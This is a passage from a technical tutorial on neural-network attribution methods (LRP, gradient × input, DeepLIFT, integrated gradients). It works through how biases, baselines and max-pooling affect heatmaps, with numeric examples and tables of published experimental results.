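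Kindermans and colleagues also concluded that LRP-0 gives a valid decomposition of the function a ReLU network computes, but rests on the assumption that the data contain no noise or distracting patterns. Suppose $x_1$ measures a signal plus a disturbance, and $x_2$ measures the disturbance alone. The output $S = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. If the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 10, the inputs are 11 and 10, and both LRP-0 and gradient × input give contributions of 11 and −10. These numbers describe the network's arithmetic correctly, but they are misleading about where the signal is, because $x_2$ contains none of it. The weights are misleading in the same way, since $x_2$ has a weight of −1.

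### Slope against derivative

With curved activation functions the two methods separate, and the effect on an attribution can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Take a network without hidden layers that uses the hyperbolic tangent,

$$S = \tanh(x_1) + \tanh(x_2), \qquad x = (2,\ 0.5)$$

whose score is $0.96 + 0.46 = 1.43$ after rounding. LRP-0 gives the inputs 0.96 and 0.46, exactly what each one adds to the score. Gradient × input gives 0.14 and 0.39. It ranks the smaller contribution first and accounts for little more than a third of the score, because the curve has almost flattened out at 2 and a further increase in $x_1$ would barely matter.

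Ancona and colleagues give the slope a useful interpretation. If $f(0) = 0$, then $f(z)/z$ is the average of the derivative over all values between 0 and $z$:

$$\frac{f(z)}{z} = \frac{1}{z}\int_0^z f'(t)\,dt$$

The derivative rule uses the slope of $f$ only at $z$, while the slope rule uses the average slope between 0 and $z$. Because the ratio $f(z)/z$ is an average, it stays bounded near $z = 0$, where it approaches $f'(0)$. For the tangent function, both rules multiply by nearly 1 there.

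The interpretation fails if $f(0)$ isn't zero. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, and the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU given by $\ln(1 + e^z)$, is 0.69.

| Activation function | $z$ | Slope $f(z)/z$ | Derivative $f'(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
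| Sigmoid | −0.01 | −49.75 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 69.8 | 0.50 |

At $z = 0.01$, the sigmoid's slope measured from the origin, $\sigma(z)/z$, is about 200 times its derivative, and this slope changes sign when $z$ does. The unit would output 0.5 even without any input, but the normalized rule still divides all of its relevance among inputs whose contributions add up to only 0.01. If those contributions are 1 and −0.99 and the unit's relevance is 0.5025, the inputs receive about 50 and −50.

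### Tests on trained networks

Ancona and colleagues checked whether these differences matter in practice. Their test, Sensitivity-n, requires that when $n$ input features are set to zero, the score should fall by the sum of those features' attributions. None of the methods can fully meet this requirement in a nonlinear network, so they measured how close each one came. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random subsets of $n$ features and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in the score. They varied $n$ from one feature to about 80% of them and averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset.

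The comparison covered gradient × input, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and two further methods. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Occlusion-1 sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in the score. The networks were as follows:

| Data | Networks | Activation functions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | one fully connected, one convolutional | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus, each in its own network | 97.9–99.1% |
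| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | convolutional | ReLU | 80.5% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Inception V3 | as in the published network | 95.9% on 1,000 images |
| IMDB (film reviews) | one fully connected, one recurrent (LSTM) | ReLU in the hidden layers | 87.3% each |

In networks with only ReLUs, LRP-ε and gradient × input gave the same results, as the proof requires. With sigmoid and softplus, LRP-ε failed, concentrating the attribution on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues suspected that very large values of $f(z)/z$ at small $z$ were the cause, but didn't test this directly. Poor classification accuracy doesn't explain the failure, since the fully connected digit classifiers with sigmoid and softplus both reached 98.1%, the same as the one with the hyperbolic tangent.

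Where both rules behaved well, the slope rule wasn't always better. In the fully connected tanh network, gradient × input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other backward-pass methods did. On the film reviews, the fully connected network was so shallow that it behaved almost like a linear model, and all the methods agreed. The recurrent network has gates that multiply two signals, and LRP needs additional rules for these gates.

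The digit images ranged from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke, so setting a pixel to zero turned it mid-grey rather than removing it. The correlations therefore measure how well each method predicts the effect of greying out pixels. The failure with sigmoid and softplus doesn't depend on this detail, because the slope rule's formula gives huge factors near zero.

Relevance and sensitivity are still easy to confuse. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to predict time series, then used them to infer which past variables influenced which later ones. Their theorem identifies an influence by a nonzero derivative of the prediction with respect to the past variable. In practice, they used the average absolute relevance from a version of LRP for transformers instead of the derivative, partly because it is less noisy, and kept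 the $k$ largest values for each predicted variable. In a ReLU network, relevance contains the input's value as a factor. This hardly affects whether relevance is zero, but it can affect which values are largest, since a variable with large numbers gets more relevance than an equally influential one with small numbers. The theorem doesn't cover this ranking, though the method matched or beat established alternatives in simulations.

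### From relevance to weight updates

The backward signal that produces a heatmap is also the one that trains a network. A weight $w_{ij}$ affects the score only through the weighted sum $z_j$, and raising the weight slightly raises $z_j$ by $x_i$ times as much. Hence

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_i\,\tilde g_j$$

For training, the same pass starts from the derivative of the loss (a measure of the network's error) with respect to the score. If the small network should have produced 5 instead of 6 and the loss is half the squared error, the starting number is $6 - 5 = 1$ and every signal is the same as before. With a target of 4, the starting number is 2 and every signal doubles. In a classifier, the training pass usually starts from all the class scores at once, whereas a heatmap normally starts from one.

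Relevance has a direct connection to these weight derivatives. Let $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ be the message from unit $j$ to unit $i$, the part of $j$'s relevance that passes along one connection. In the new variables,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,\tilde R_j = w_{ij}\,x_i\,\tilde g_j$$

In a ReLU network this equals the weight times the derivative of the score with respect to it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

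The connection from $x_1$ to $h_1$ has a weight of 1, the input is 2 and the signal at $h_1$ is 2, so the message is $1 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 4$. The score's derivative with respect to this weight is also $2 \cdot 2 = 4$. Raising the weight to 1.1 confirms this, because $h_1$ rises to 3.2 and the score rises by 0.4 to 6.4. The connection from $m$ to the score has a weight of 2 and a derivative of 3, so its message is 6. An input's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives, so a heatmap summarizes how much the score depends on the weights applied to each pixel, with each weight's derivative multiplied by the weight itself.

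Weber and colleagues used relevance messages to train networks, in a method called layer-wise feedback propagation. The method gives each output unit a reward that is positive if the unit helped to solve the task and negative if it did harm. It then uses the rules of LRP to distribute the reward among all the connections. Each weight changes in proportion to its connection's share multiplied by the weight's sign, so a helpful connection becomes stronger whether its weight is positive or negative.

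For ReLU networks and the LRP-0 rule, they proved that this is a form of gradient descent. The initial reward has to be the output times the negative derivative of the loss $L$, and the update with learning rate $\eta$ is then

$$w_{ij}^{\text{new}} = w_{ij} - \eta\,|w_{ij}|\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

The reward on a connection is the weight times the negative derivative of the loss. Feedback propagation multiplies this reward by the sign of the weight, so its step is the gradient descent step scaled by the weight's absolute value. A weight of exactly zero therefore never changes under feedback propagation. With a target of 5 and a learning rate of 0.01, both methods move the weight from $x_1$ to $h_1$ from 1 to 0.96. The weight of 2 between $m$ and the score moves to 1.97 under gradient descent and to 1.94 under feedback propagation.

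On three small artificial datasets, the method reached the same accuracy as gradient descent, at a learning rate about a hundred times lower, and left more weights close to zero. Given the theorem, one would expect a ReLU network to train successfully. Weber and colleagues stress that the equivalence isn't exact in practice, because all their experiments used $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ for stability, and a small difference in an upper layer can grow through the lower layers until it reverses the sign of an update.

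The method is more useful where the theorem doesn't apply. The reward need not come from a differentiable loss; a penalty of −1 for each class that wrongly scores above the correct one is enough. The activation functions don't need a useful derivative either. Weber and colleagues trained spiking neural networks, whose units either fire or don't, without the smooth approximation of the step function that gradient training requires. In these networks, the slope rule carries back a signal that the derivative rule would have lost.

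### Relevance maps as a training target

The training loss can also include relevance. If a network tells dogs from wolves by the snow behind the wolves, one could mark the animals in the training images and penalize relevance that falls outside them. The relevance rules are formulas in the weights and unit values, so the relevance map can be differentiated like any other part of the network. However, an informal trial on a small MNIST-based problem failed because the network learned to satisfy the relevance measure without adopting the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

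Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, made the idea work with a more elaborate loss. They computed an LRP-ε map for every class, using $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a special rule for the first layer. If they had penalized only the winning class, the network could still have used the background to lower the scores of all the other classes. The loss penalizes background relevance relative to the foreground average, so the network cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking the whole map. A second term keeps the total foreground relevance within a normal range.

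To test the method, they added a circle, square or triangle to the background of each training image, with the shape indicating the class. An ordinary classifier for three dog breeds got 192 of 201 test images right when the shapes were present, 89 when they were absent, and 10 when they indicated the wrong class. The classifier trained on relevance maps was practically unaffected, with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, of about 0.55 in all three conditions. On chest X-rays from hospitals that hadn't supplied training images, it distinguished COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs with an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary classifier. The method needs an outline of the foreground in every image during training, but not afterwards.

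Bassi and colleagues also trained networks with gradient × input maps in place of LRP maps. Since the two are equal in a ReLU network when $\varepsilon$ is negligible, this is an indirect test of what the remaining differences are worth:

| Task with misleading shapes | Network | LRP-ε maps | Gradient × input maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | VGG-19 | 0.548 | 0.545 |
| COVID-19 | DenseNet121 | 0.775 | 0.417 |
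| Facial attributes | DenseNet121 | 0.807 | 0.503 |

The numbers are F1 scores on images whose shapes indicated the wrong class. The two kinds of map did equally well with the 19-layer network, but LRP-ε did much better with the 121-layer one. Bassi and colleagues attribute this to the greater noise of gradient × input in deep networks. That fits the formula for LRP-ε, which weakens the signals of barely active units at every layer, and therefore more times in a deeper network. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of $\varepsilon$, because the LRP maps also used a different rule for the first layer and the two networks were tested on different tasks. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024), a follow-up on the same problem, reports that training to suppress background relevance converged better with LRP-ε than with either LRP-0 or gradient × input, which suggests that the stabilizing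 term is what helped.

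## Conservation, biases and the choice of baseline

In the small network, the contributions of 4 and 2 add up to the score of 6. LRP guarantees this by design. Montavon and colleagues require the shares that a unit passes down to add up to the unit's own relevance. If every unit meets this requirement, the relevances in each layer add up to the score, a property known as conservation. Gradient × input also conserves the score here, although the chain rule does not impose a fixed total.

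### Conservation from scaling

The explanation lies in how the network responds to scaling. If we multiply every input by a positive number $t$, a weighted sum without a bias grows by the same factor. So does a ReLU, because $\max(tz, 0) = t\max(z, 0)$, and so does a maximum, because the largest input stays the largest. A network built from these three steps therefore satisfies

$$f(t x) = t\,f(x) \quad \text{for } t > 0$$

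Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous. In the small network, doubling the input from $(2, 1)$ to $(4, 2)$ doubles the score from 6 to 12.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions follows in two steps. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ gives $\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx) = f(x)$, and setting $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = f(x)$$

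The left side is the sum of the gradient × input contributions. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves the result this way for ReLU networks without biases. The result also holds at every hidden layer, because the part of the network above that layer is homogeneous too. Summing value times backward signal over the three ReLU units at $(2, 1)$ gives $3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 4 = 6$.

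Conservation is therefore no reason to prefer relevance methods to gradients in these networks, but it is a reason when the activation function isn't homogeneous. In the earlier example with two hyperbolic tangents, the LRP-0 attributions added up to the whole score of 1.43, while those from gradient × input added up to only 0.53. Even then, conservation is a weak requirement, since the attributions (6, 0) and (1000, −994) also add up to 6.

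### What a bias does to the sum

A bias doesn't grow with the input, so it breaks the scaling property. Take a single unit whose output is the score,

$$z = 0.01\,x + 2.99, \qquad x = 1$$

The output is 3, and doubling $x$ raises it only to 3.01. Gradient × input gives $x$ a contribution of 0.01 and leaves 2.99 unexplained.

The result of LRP-0 depends on whether the denominator includes the bias. If it does, $x$ receives $\frac{0.01}{3} \cdot 3 = 0.01$, the same as gradient × input. If it doesn't, $x$ receives $\frac{0.01}{0.01} \cdot 3 = 3$. The second version conserves the score exactly but is misleading, because setting $x$ to zero would still leave an output of 2.99. Exact conservation over the inputs alone is possible only if the biases receive no relevance, and *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) recommends training the model with zero biases for that purpose.

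Leaving out the bias also exposes the rule to the near-cancellation described earlier. Suppose the unit has two inputs that contribute 0.50 and −0.49 instead of one that contributes 0.01. The rule multiplies each contribution by $3 / 0.01 = 300$, so the inputs receive 150 and −147. If the second contribution then changes to −0.51, the output falls only from 3 to 2.98, but the shares become −149 and 152. With the bias in the denominator, each input receives its own contribution, so the second share changes only from −0.49 to −0.51 and the first stays at 0.50.

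The stabilizing constant of LRP-ε limits the size of these shares. For the unit with one input, it has the following effect on the relevance of $x$:

| Denominator | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the bias | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Leaves out the bias | 3.00 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Large constants occur in practice. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to images of tissue with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected layers and writes the rule without a bias. The constant prevents the bias from inflating the share of $x$, but some relevance is lost without being assigned to anything, and the amount lost depends on $\varepsilon$.

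Adding $\varepsilon$ does not remove the jump either. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two inputs receive relevances of about 13.6 and −13.4 before the small change, and −13.5 and 13.8 after it. The jump remains because the bias keeps the unit's relevance near 3 while the sum of the contributions changes sign. In the small network, LRP-ε was continuous when $h_3$ switched on because $h_3$'s relevance grew from zero.

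### Giving the bias its own share

A more direct solution is to count the bias as a contributor. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) does this with the same extra input of 1 that Kindermans, Müller and colleagues used in their proof. In the example, $x$ receives 0.01 and the extra input receives 2.99. The relevances of the real inputs no longer add up to the score unless the bias's relevance is included.

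Euler's theorem extends to this case. If we scale the inputs and all the biases of a ReLU network by $t$, the score scales by $t$ as well, and therefore

$$S = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j}$$

A bias enters its unit's weighted sum directly, so $\partial S / \partial b_j$ is the backward signal $\tilde g_j$ that the gradient computation already produces. For example, if the first unit of the small network has a bias of 1, then $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$. At $(2, 1)$, $h_1$ is 4 and the score is 8. The backward signals don't change, so the inputs still contribute 4 and 2, and the bias contributes $1 \cdot 2 = 2$.

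These shares are hard to show in a heatmap because a bias has no obvious place in the image. For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method gives it one. A convolution adds the same bias at every position of the filter, but the backward signal varies by position, so multiplying the two gives a map. Each point of the map depends on the patch of the layer below that the filter covered there. FullGrad adds the maps from all convolutional layers to the gradient × input map.

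The same accounting applies to other constants. Many networks contain normalization layers that subtract stored averages, which act as implicit biases. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these were often much larger than the explicit biases. A curved activation function also has an implicit bias, equal to its value minus the product of its derivative and its input. For the hyperbolic tangent at 2, this is $0.96 - 0.14 = 0.82$, the amount that gradient × input did not attribute to $x_1$ in the earlier example.

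Before adding the maps, FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image, so the final picture no longer adds up to the score. FullGrad did well in two tests. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the lowest-ranked pixels of ImageNet photographs, the output changed less with FullGrad's ranking than with rankings from the gradient, integrated gradients or two other methods. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels from a set of small photographs and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell most with FullGrad's ranking. However, the same processing did badly on a handwritten-digit task that depends on the sign of each contribution, so the results support this way of combining the maps more than the decomposition.

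*Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019) spreads the biases over the inputs. Around any given image, a ReLU network behaves like a linear function $w \cdot x + b$, whose constant $b$ combines the effects of all the biases. The method's backward pass starts at the output, assigns each layer's bias to the units that feed the layer, and combines it with the bias of the layer below. This gives every pixel a share of $b$ as well as a gradient.

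Spreading requires a further choice, because the bias is the same whatever the inputs are. In the small network with the added bias, an equal split is one possibility:

| Treatment of the bias | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of LRP-0's denominator | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Constant input, or a map of its own | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Spread equally over the inputs | 5 | 3 | 0 |

All three rows add up to 8, but only the middle row separates the contributions that depend on the inputs from the one that doesn't.

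Separating the bias from the inputs has a drawback when the bias acts as a threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with one input and a bias of −10. At $x = 9.9$ the unit is off, and the contributions of the input and the bias are both zero. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1, but gradient × input assigns 10.1 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. These add up to the correct output, but a heatmap that shows only the inputs jumps from 0 to 10.1.

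### DeepLIFT and the silent ReLU

Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this jump with DeepLIFT, which explains a difference from the baseline instead of a value. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the forward runs on the input and on the baseline, the contributions $C_i$ have to satisfy

$$\sum_i C_i = \Delta S = S(x) - S(x')$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. In later work the usual name for this requirement is completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that it gives a meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. A contribution of −2 means that the input accounts for two points by which the score is lower than at the baseline.

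DeepLIFT's backward pass uses multipliers, which are contributions divided by differences. If $m_{xt}$ is the multiplier from a unit $x$ to a later unit $t$, then $C_{xt} = m_{xt}\,\Delta x$. Multipliers combine in the same way as derivatives:

$$m_{xt} = \sum_y m_{xy}\,m_{yt}$$

The sum runs over the units $y$ between $x$ and $t$. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight, because the bias is the same in both runs and cancels in the difference. For an activation function, DeepLIFT's basic rule, called Rescale, uses

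$$m = \frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}$$

where $z^0$ is the weighted sum in the baseline run. This is the slope of the straight line between two points on the curve. It becomes the slope rule $f(z)/z$ if $z^0$ and $f(0)$ are both zero, and it approaches the derivative as the two runs converge. DeepLIFT thus fits the same scheme as the other methods, with the gradient rule for weighted sums and a new rule for activations. (Its treatment of a maximum is a variant of the max rule.) For the ReLU with a threshold at 10 and a baseline of zero, the contribution of $x$ is 0 at 9.9 and 0.1 at 10.1.

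The baseline also lets an inactive unit contribute. In their first paper on DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs whose only ReLU is off. The following weights reproduce their numbers:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 + 2), \qquad S = 0.2\,y + 0.1$$

At the baseline $(0, 0)$, $y$ is 2 and the score is 0.5. At $(-1, -1)$, the weighted sum is −1, so $y$ is 0 and the score is 0.1. The gradient there is zero, so gradient × input assigns zero to both inputs, even though their joint change from the baseline turns the unit off and lowers the score by 0.4.

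DeepLIFT compares the two runs. The weighted sum fell by 3 and the ReLU's value by 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 2/3. The contributions are

$$x_1:\ (-1)\cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 0.2 = -0.13, \qquad x_2:\ (-1)\cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 0.2 = -0.27$$

and they add up to −0.4. The zero gradient is still correct as a statement about sensitivity, because a slight change in either input wouldn't switch the unit back on.

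The group tested DeepLIFT on artificial DNA sequences, where they knew which patterns mattered. In the first experiment, a network had to distinguish 200-letter sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from those containing only one. In the example they show, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but gradient × input missed GATA.

The 2017 experiment was more thorough. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted up to three copies of the patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. They trained a single network to detect each pattern and the presence of both, and used the average letter frequencies as the baseline for every method that multiplies by the input. With gradient × input, the importance of a pattern rose suddenly at a certain match strength and then barely increased, as expected from the threshold example. With DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, it rose more gradually.

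DeepLIFT's basic rule, Rescale, still sometimes missed TAL1 when the task was to detect both patterns, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients. A different DeepLIFT rule, which separates positive from negative contributions, corrected the error. The problem with thresholds also seems to depend on the data. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did no better than gradient × input at finding which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another.

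### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients starts from the same objection to zero gradients, but uses only ordinary derivatives. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, multiply the gradient's average along the line from the baseline by the total change in each input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

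The contributions add up to $S(x) - S(x')$ because they accumulate every small change in the score along the line. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and each point needs its own gradient computation. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass after its two forward passes.

Their example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, but along the path from 0 to 2 it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives $x$ a contribution of $2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$.

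Srinivas and Fleuret apply their decomposition to the same function and assign $x$ zero relevance. At $x = 2$ the ReLU outputs zero, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant at the front of the formula. Both answers are correct, because the constant produces the present output and the change in $x$ produced the rise from 0 to 1. They prefer to credit the constant because the answer then doesn't depend on a baseline.

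The contributions depend considerably on the baseline. In the original small network, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives the contributions of 4 and 2 found earlier. A baseline of $(1, 2)$ has a score of 10. The unit $h_3$ is on for the first half of the line from this baseline to the input and off for the second, so the gradient is $(-2, 6)$ and then $(2, 2)$, with an average of $(0, 4)$. Since $x_1$ rises by 1 and $x_2$ falls by 1, the contributions are 0 and −4. These account for the drop from 10 to 6, and DeepLIFT gives the same numbers, but the contribution of $x_1$ has gone from 4 to 0.

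### Removing the biases

The baseline of $(0, 0)$ made no difference to the contributions in the small network because scaling a homogeneous function's input doesn't change its gradient. The gradient is therefore the same everywhere along the line from zero to $x$, and integrated gradients reduces to gradient × input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves this and recommends building networks without biases, so that one backward pass can replace the integral.

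Three image classifiers were trained on ImageNet with and without biases. The accuracy below is the percentage of images whose correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The difference is the average relative gap between gradient × input and a numerical approximation of integrated gradients.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
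|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56 | 91.12 | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points. In the ordinary networks, which have biases, gradient × input and integrated gradients gave almost completely different results, so we can't assume that the two methods are equal there just because they are equal in a network without biases.

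The saving in computation matters most when attributions are part of the training loss, as in the experiments with background relevance. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network on medical survey data with a loss that rewards sparse attributions, using one gradient computation per example. Another method, which averages gradients over random baselines, needed about 32 per example to match their results.

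Networks without biases also tolerate low contrast. Multiplying an image by 0.3 multiplies every class score by 0.3, so the ranking of the classes stays the same, whereas the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply. But a network without biases must output zero for an input of zero, which may not suit every task. Hesse and colleagues advise checking the effect on accuracy first. Removing the biases still leaves the baseline at zero, and it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network, because removing them after training would change what the network computes.

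### Moving the zero point

Zero is often an accident of how someone encoded the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when the encoding changes and the network's behaviour doesn't. They added a constant $m$ to every input and compensated in the biases of the first layer:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + m, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = b - w \cdot m$$

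The two changes cancel in each weighted sum, so the new network gives the same output for every shifted image as the old one gave for the original. They argue that an attribution method should then also give the same map, a property they call input invariance.

In the small network, subtracting 1 from both inputs turns $(2, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Biases of 2, −1 and 0 in the three ReLU units compensate for this shift, so the score is still 6 and the gradient is still $(2, 2)$. But gradient × input now gives 2 and 0 instead of 4 and 2, and the remaining 4 comes from the bias of $h_1$.

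Kindermans and colleagues used two versions of a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, one taking pixels from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, while gradient × input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, which is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, but not when the baseline was zeros in both.

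They then showed that the black baseline can fail as well. They added a checkered box, rather than a single number, to every digit and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The box did not affect the classification, but it appeared in the maps of gradient × input and of integrated gradients with every baseline they tried. They also used a hand-drawn cat to construct a shift designed to give one chosen digit the gradient × input map they wanted.

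Whether this counts against the methods depends on what their maps are supposed to mean. A contribution is always relative to some baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point about everyday blame, where calling something a cause involves imagining its absence. In the shifted encoding, zero stands for a white pixel instead of a black one, so the two maps compare the same digit with a white image and with a black image, and they should differ. The checkered box has the same explanation, because the black image from the old encoding contains the box after the shift and so differs from a uniformly black image in the new encoding. If the baseline is shifted along with the data, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT pass the test for any constant, because the differences between input and baseline and the values inside the network stay the same.

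The experiment is therefore a stronger objection to gradient × input and LRP-0 than to baselines in general. Both methods implicitly use zero as the reference, so a change in preprocessing can alter the comparison without the user noticing.

Srinivas and Fleuret show that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They require a map to have two properties. Like the gradient, it must stay the same wherever the network behaves like the same linear function, and together with the input it must determine the score. No map with one number per input can have both properties in general, because a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a bias, which is $D + 1$ numbers, and the map has only $D$.

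Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributions of 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, and 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$. The ranking reverses even though the function is more sensitive to $x_1$ at both points. They find this counter-intuitive, but a measure of contribution should give this result, because most of the increase from the baseline to $(1.5, 1.5)$ occurs where the function is more sensitive to $x_2$.

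The choice of baseline remains a matter of judgement. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Black suits handwritten digits because it is their background. In a photograph, integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns no contribution to black pixels, even those that belong to the object. For DNA, where no letter means "absent", Shrikumar and colleagues also obtained sensible results by averaging over several shuffled versions of each sequence. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* describes DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many baselines in the same way. The contributions then add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score of the baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives the same relation for integrated gradients with random baselines. Averaging makes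 the result depend less on any single baseline, but the user still has to decide which collection of inputs counts as normal.

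## The maximum: why the gradient's rule is a special case

Gradient × input and LRP-0 agree on the small network partly because both pass everything that reaches a maximum to its largest input. The chain rule requires this for the gradient. Relevance propagation only requires the contributions to add up to the score, so it could also divide the relevance at a maximum among more than one input, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this. On the small network, this choice alone can change the contribution of $x_1$ from 4 to 14.

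### Dividing a maximum into shares

Suppose $m$ is the maximum of the values $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and has relevance $R_m$. A general rule passes on

$$R_i = s_i\,R_m, \qquad s_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i s_i = 1$$

The shares $s_i$ add up to 1, so no relevance is lost. They can't be negative, so no input receives relevance of the opposite sign. The max rule gives the largest input a share of 1 and the others a share of 0.

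These conditions allow very different divisions. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) make the same point about whole heatmaps in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Spreading a positive score evenly over all pixels satisfies both conditions, and so does assigning the whole score to the first pixel.

LRP normally uses the max rule. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), for example, redirects all relevance to the most active unit in each pool. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) calls this "winner-take-all" and notes that training treats gradients the same way. For general shares, the earlier change of variables from $R$ to $g$ gives

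$$g_i = s_i\,\frac{m}{a_i}\,g_m$$

For the winner $m/a_i = 1$, so the max rule stays the same, a step of the proof that Shrikumar and colleagues called trivial.

Other shares change form under the substitution. If each share is proportional to the input's value, then $s_i = a_i / \sum_k a_k$ and every input receives the same backward signal, $g_m\,m / \sum_k a_k$. For the values 3 and 1, both inputs receive $0.75\,g_m$, as they would if the maximum were replaced by 0.75 times the sum of the inputs.

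Dividing the gradient therefore gives a different result from dividing the relevance. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) divides the gradient in proportion to the values, as an optional addition to a method that blocks weak gradient signals. Values of 3 and 1 then receive 0.75 and 0.25 of the signal. Multiplying by the values gives 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to 2.5 instead of 3, so the rule doesn't conserve relevance. The paper recommends this division because it changes continuously with the values, which makes the maps smoother.

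### Ways to divide a maximum of 3

The following rules all divide the relevance of a maximum whose inputs are 3 and 1:

| Rule | Share of input $i$ | Share of the 3 | Share of the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule | 1 for the largest input | 1 | 0 |
| Power, $p = 1$ (proportional) | $a_i / \sum_k a_k$ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Power, $p = 2$ | $a_i^2 / \sum_k a_k^2$ | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Power, $p = 4$ | $a_i^4 / \sum_k a_k^4$ | 0.988 | 0.012 |
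| Softmax, temperature $T = 1$ | $e^{a_i/T} / \sum_k e^{a_k/T}$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Shapley | average over orders of adding the inputs | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Equal | $1/n$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Power shares come from a smooth substitute for the maximum, the $p$-norm:

$$\|a\|_p = \Big(\sum_i a_i^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

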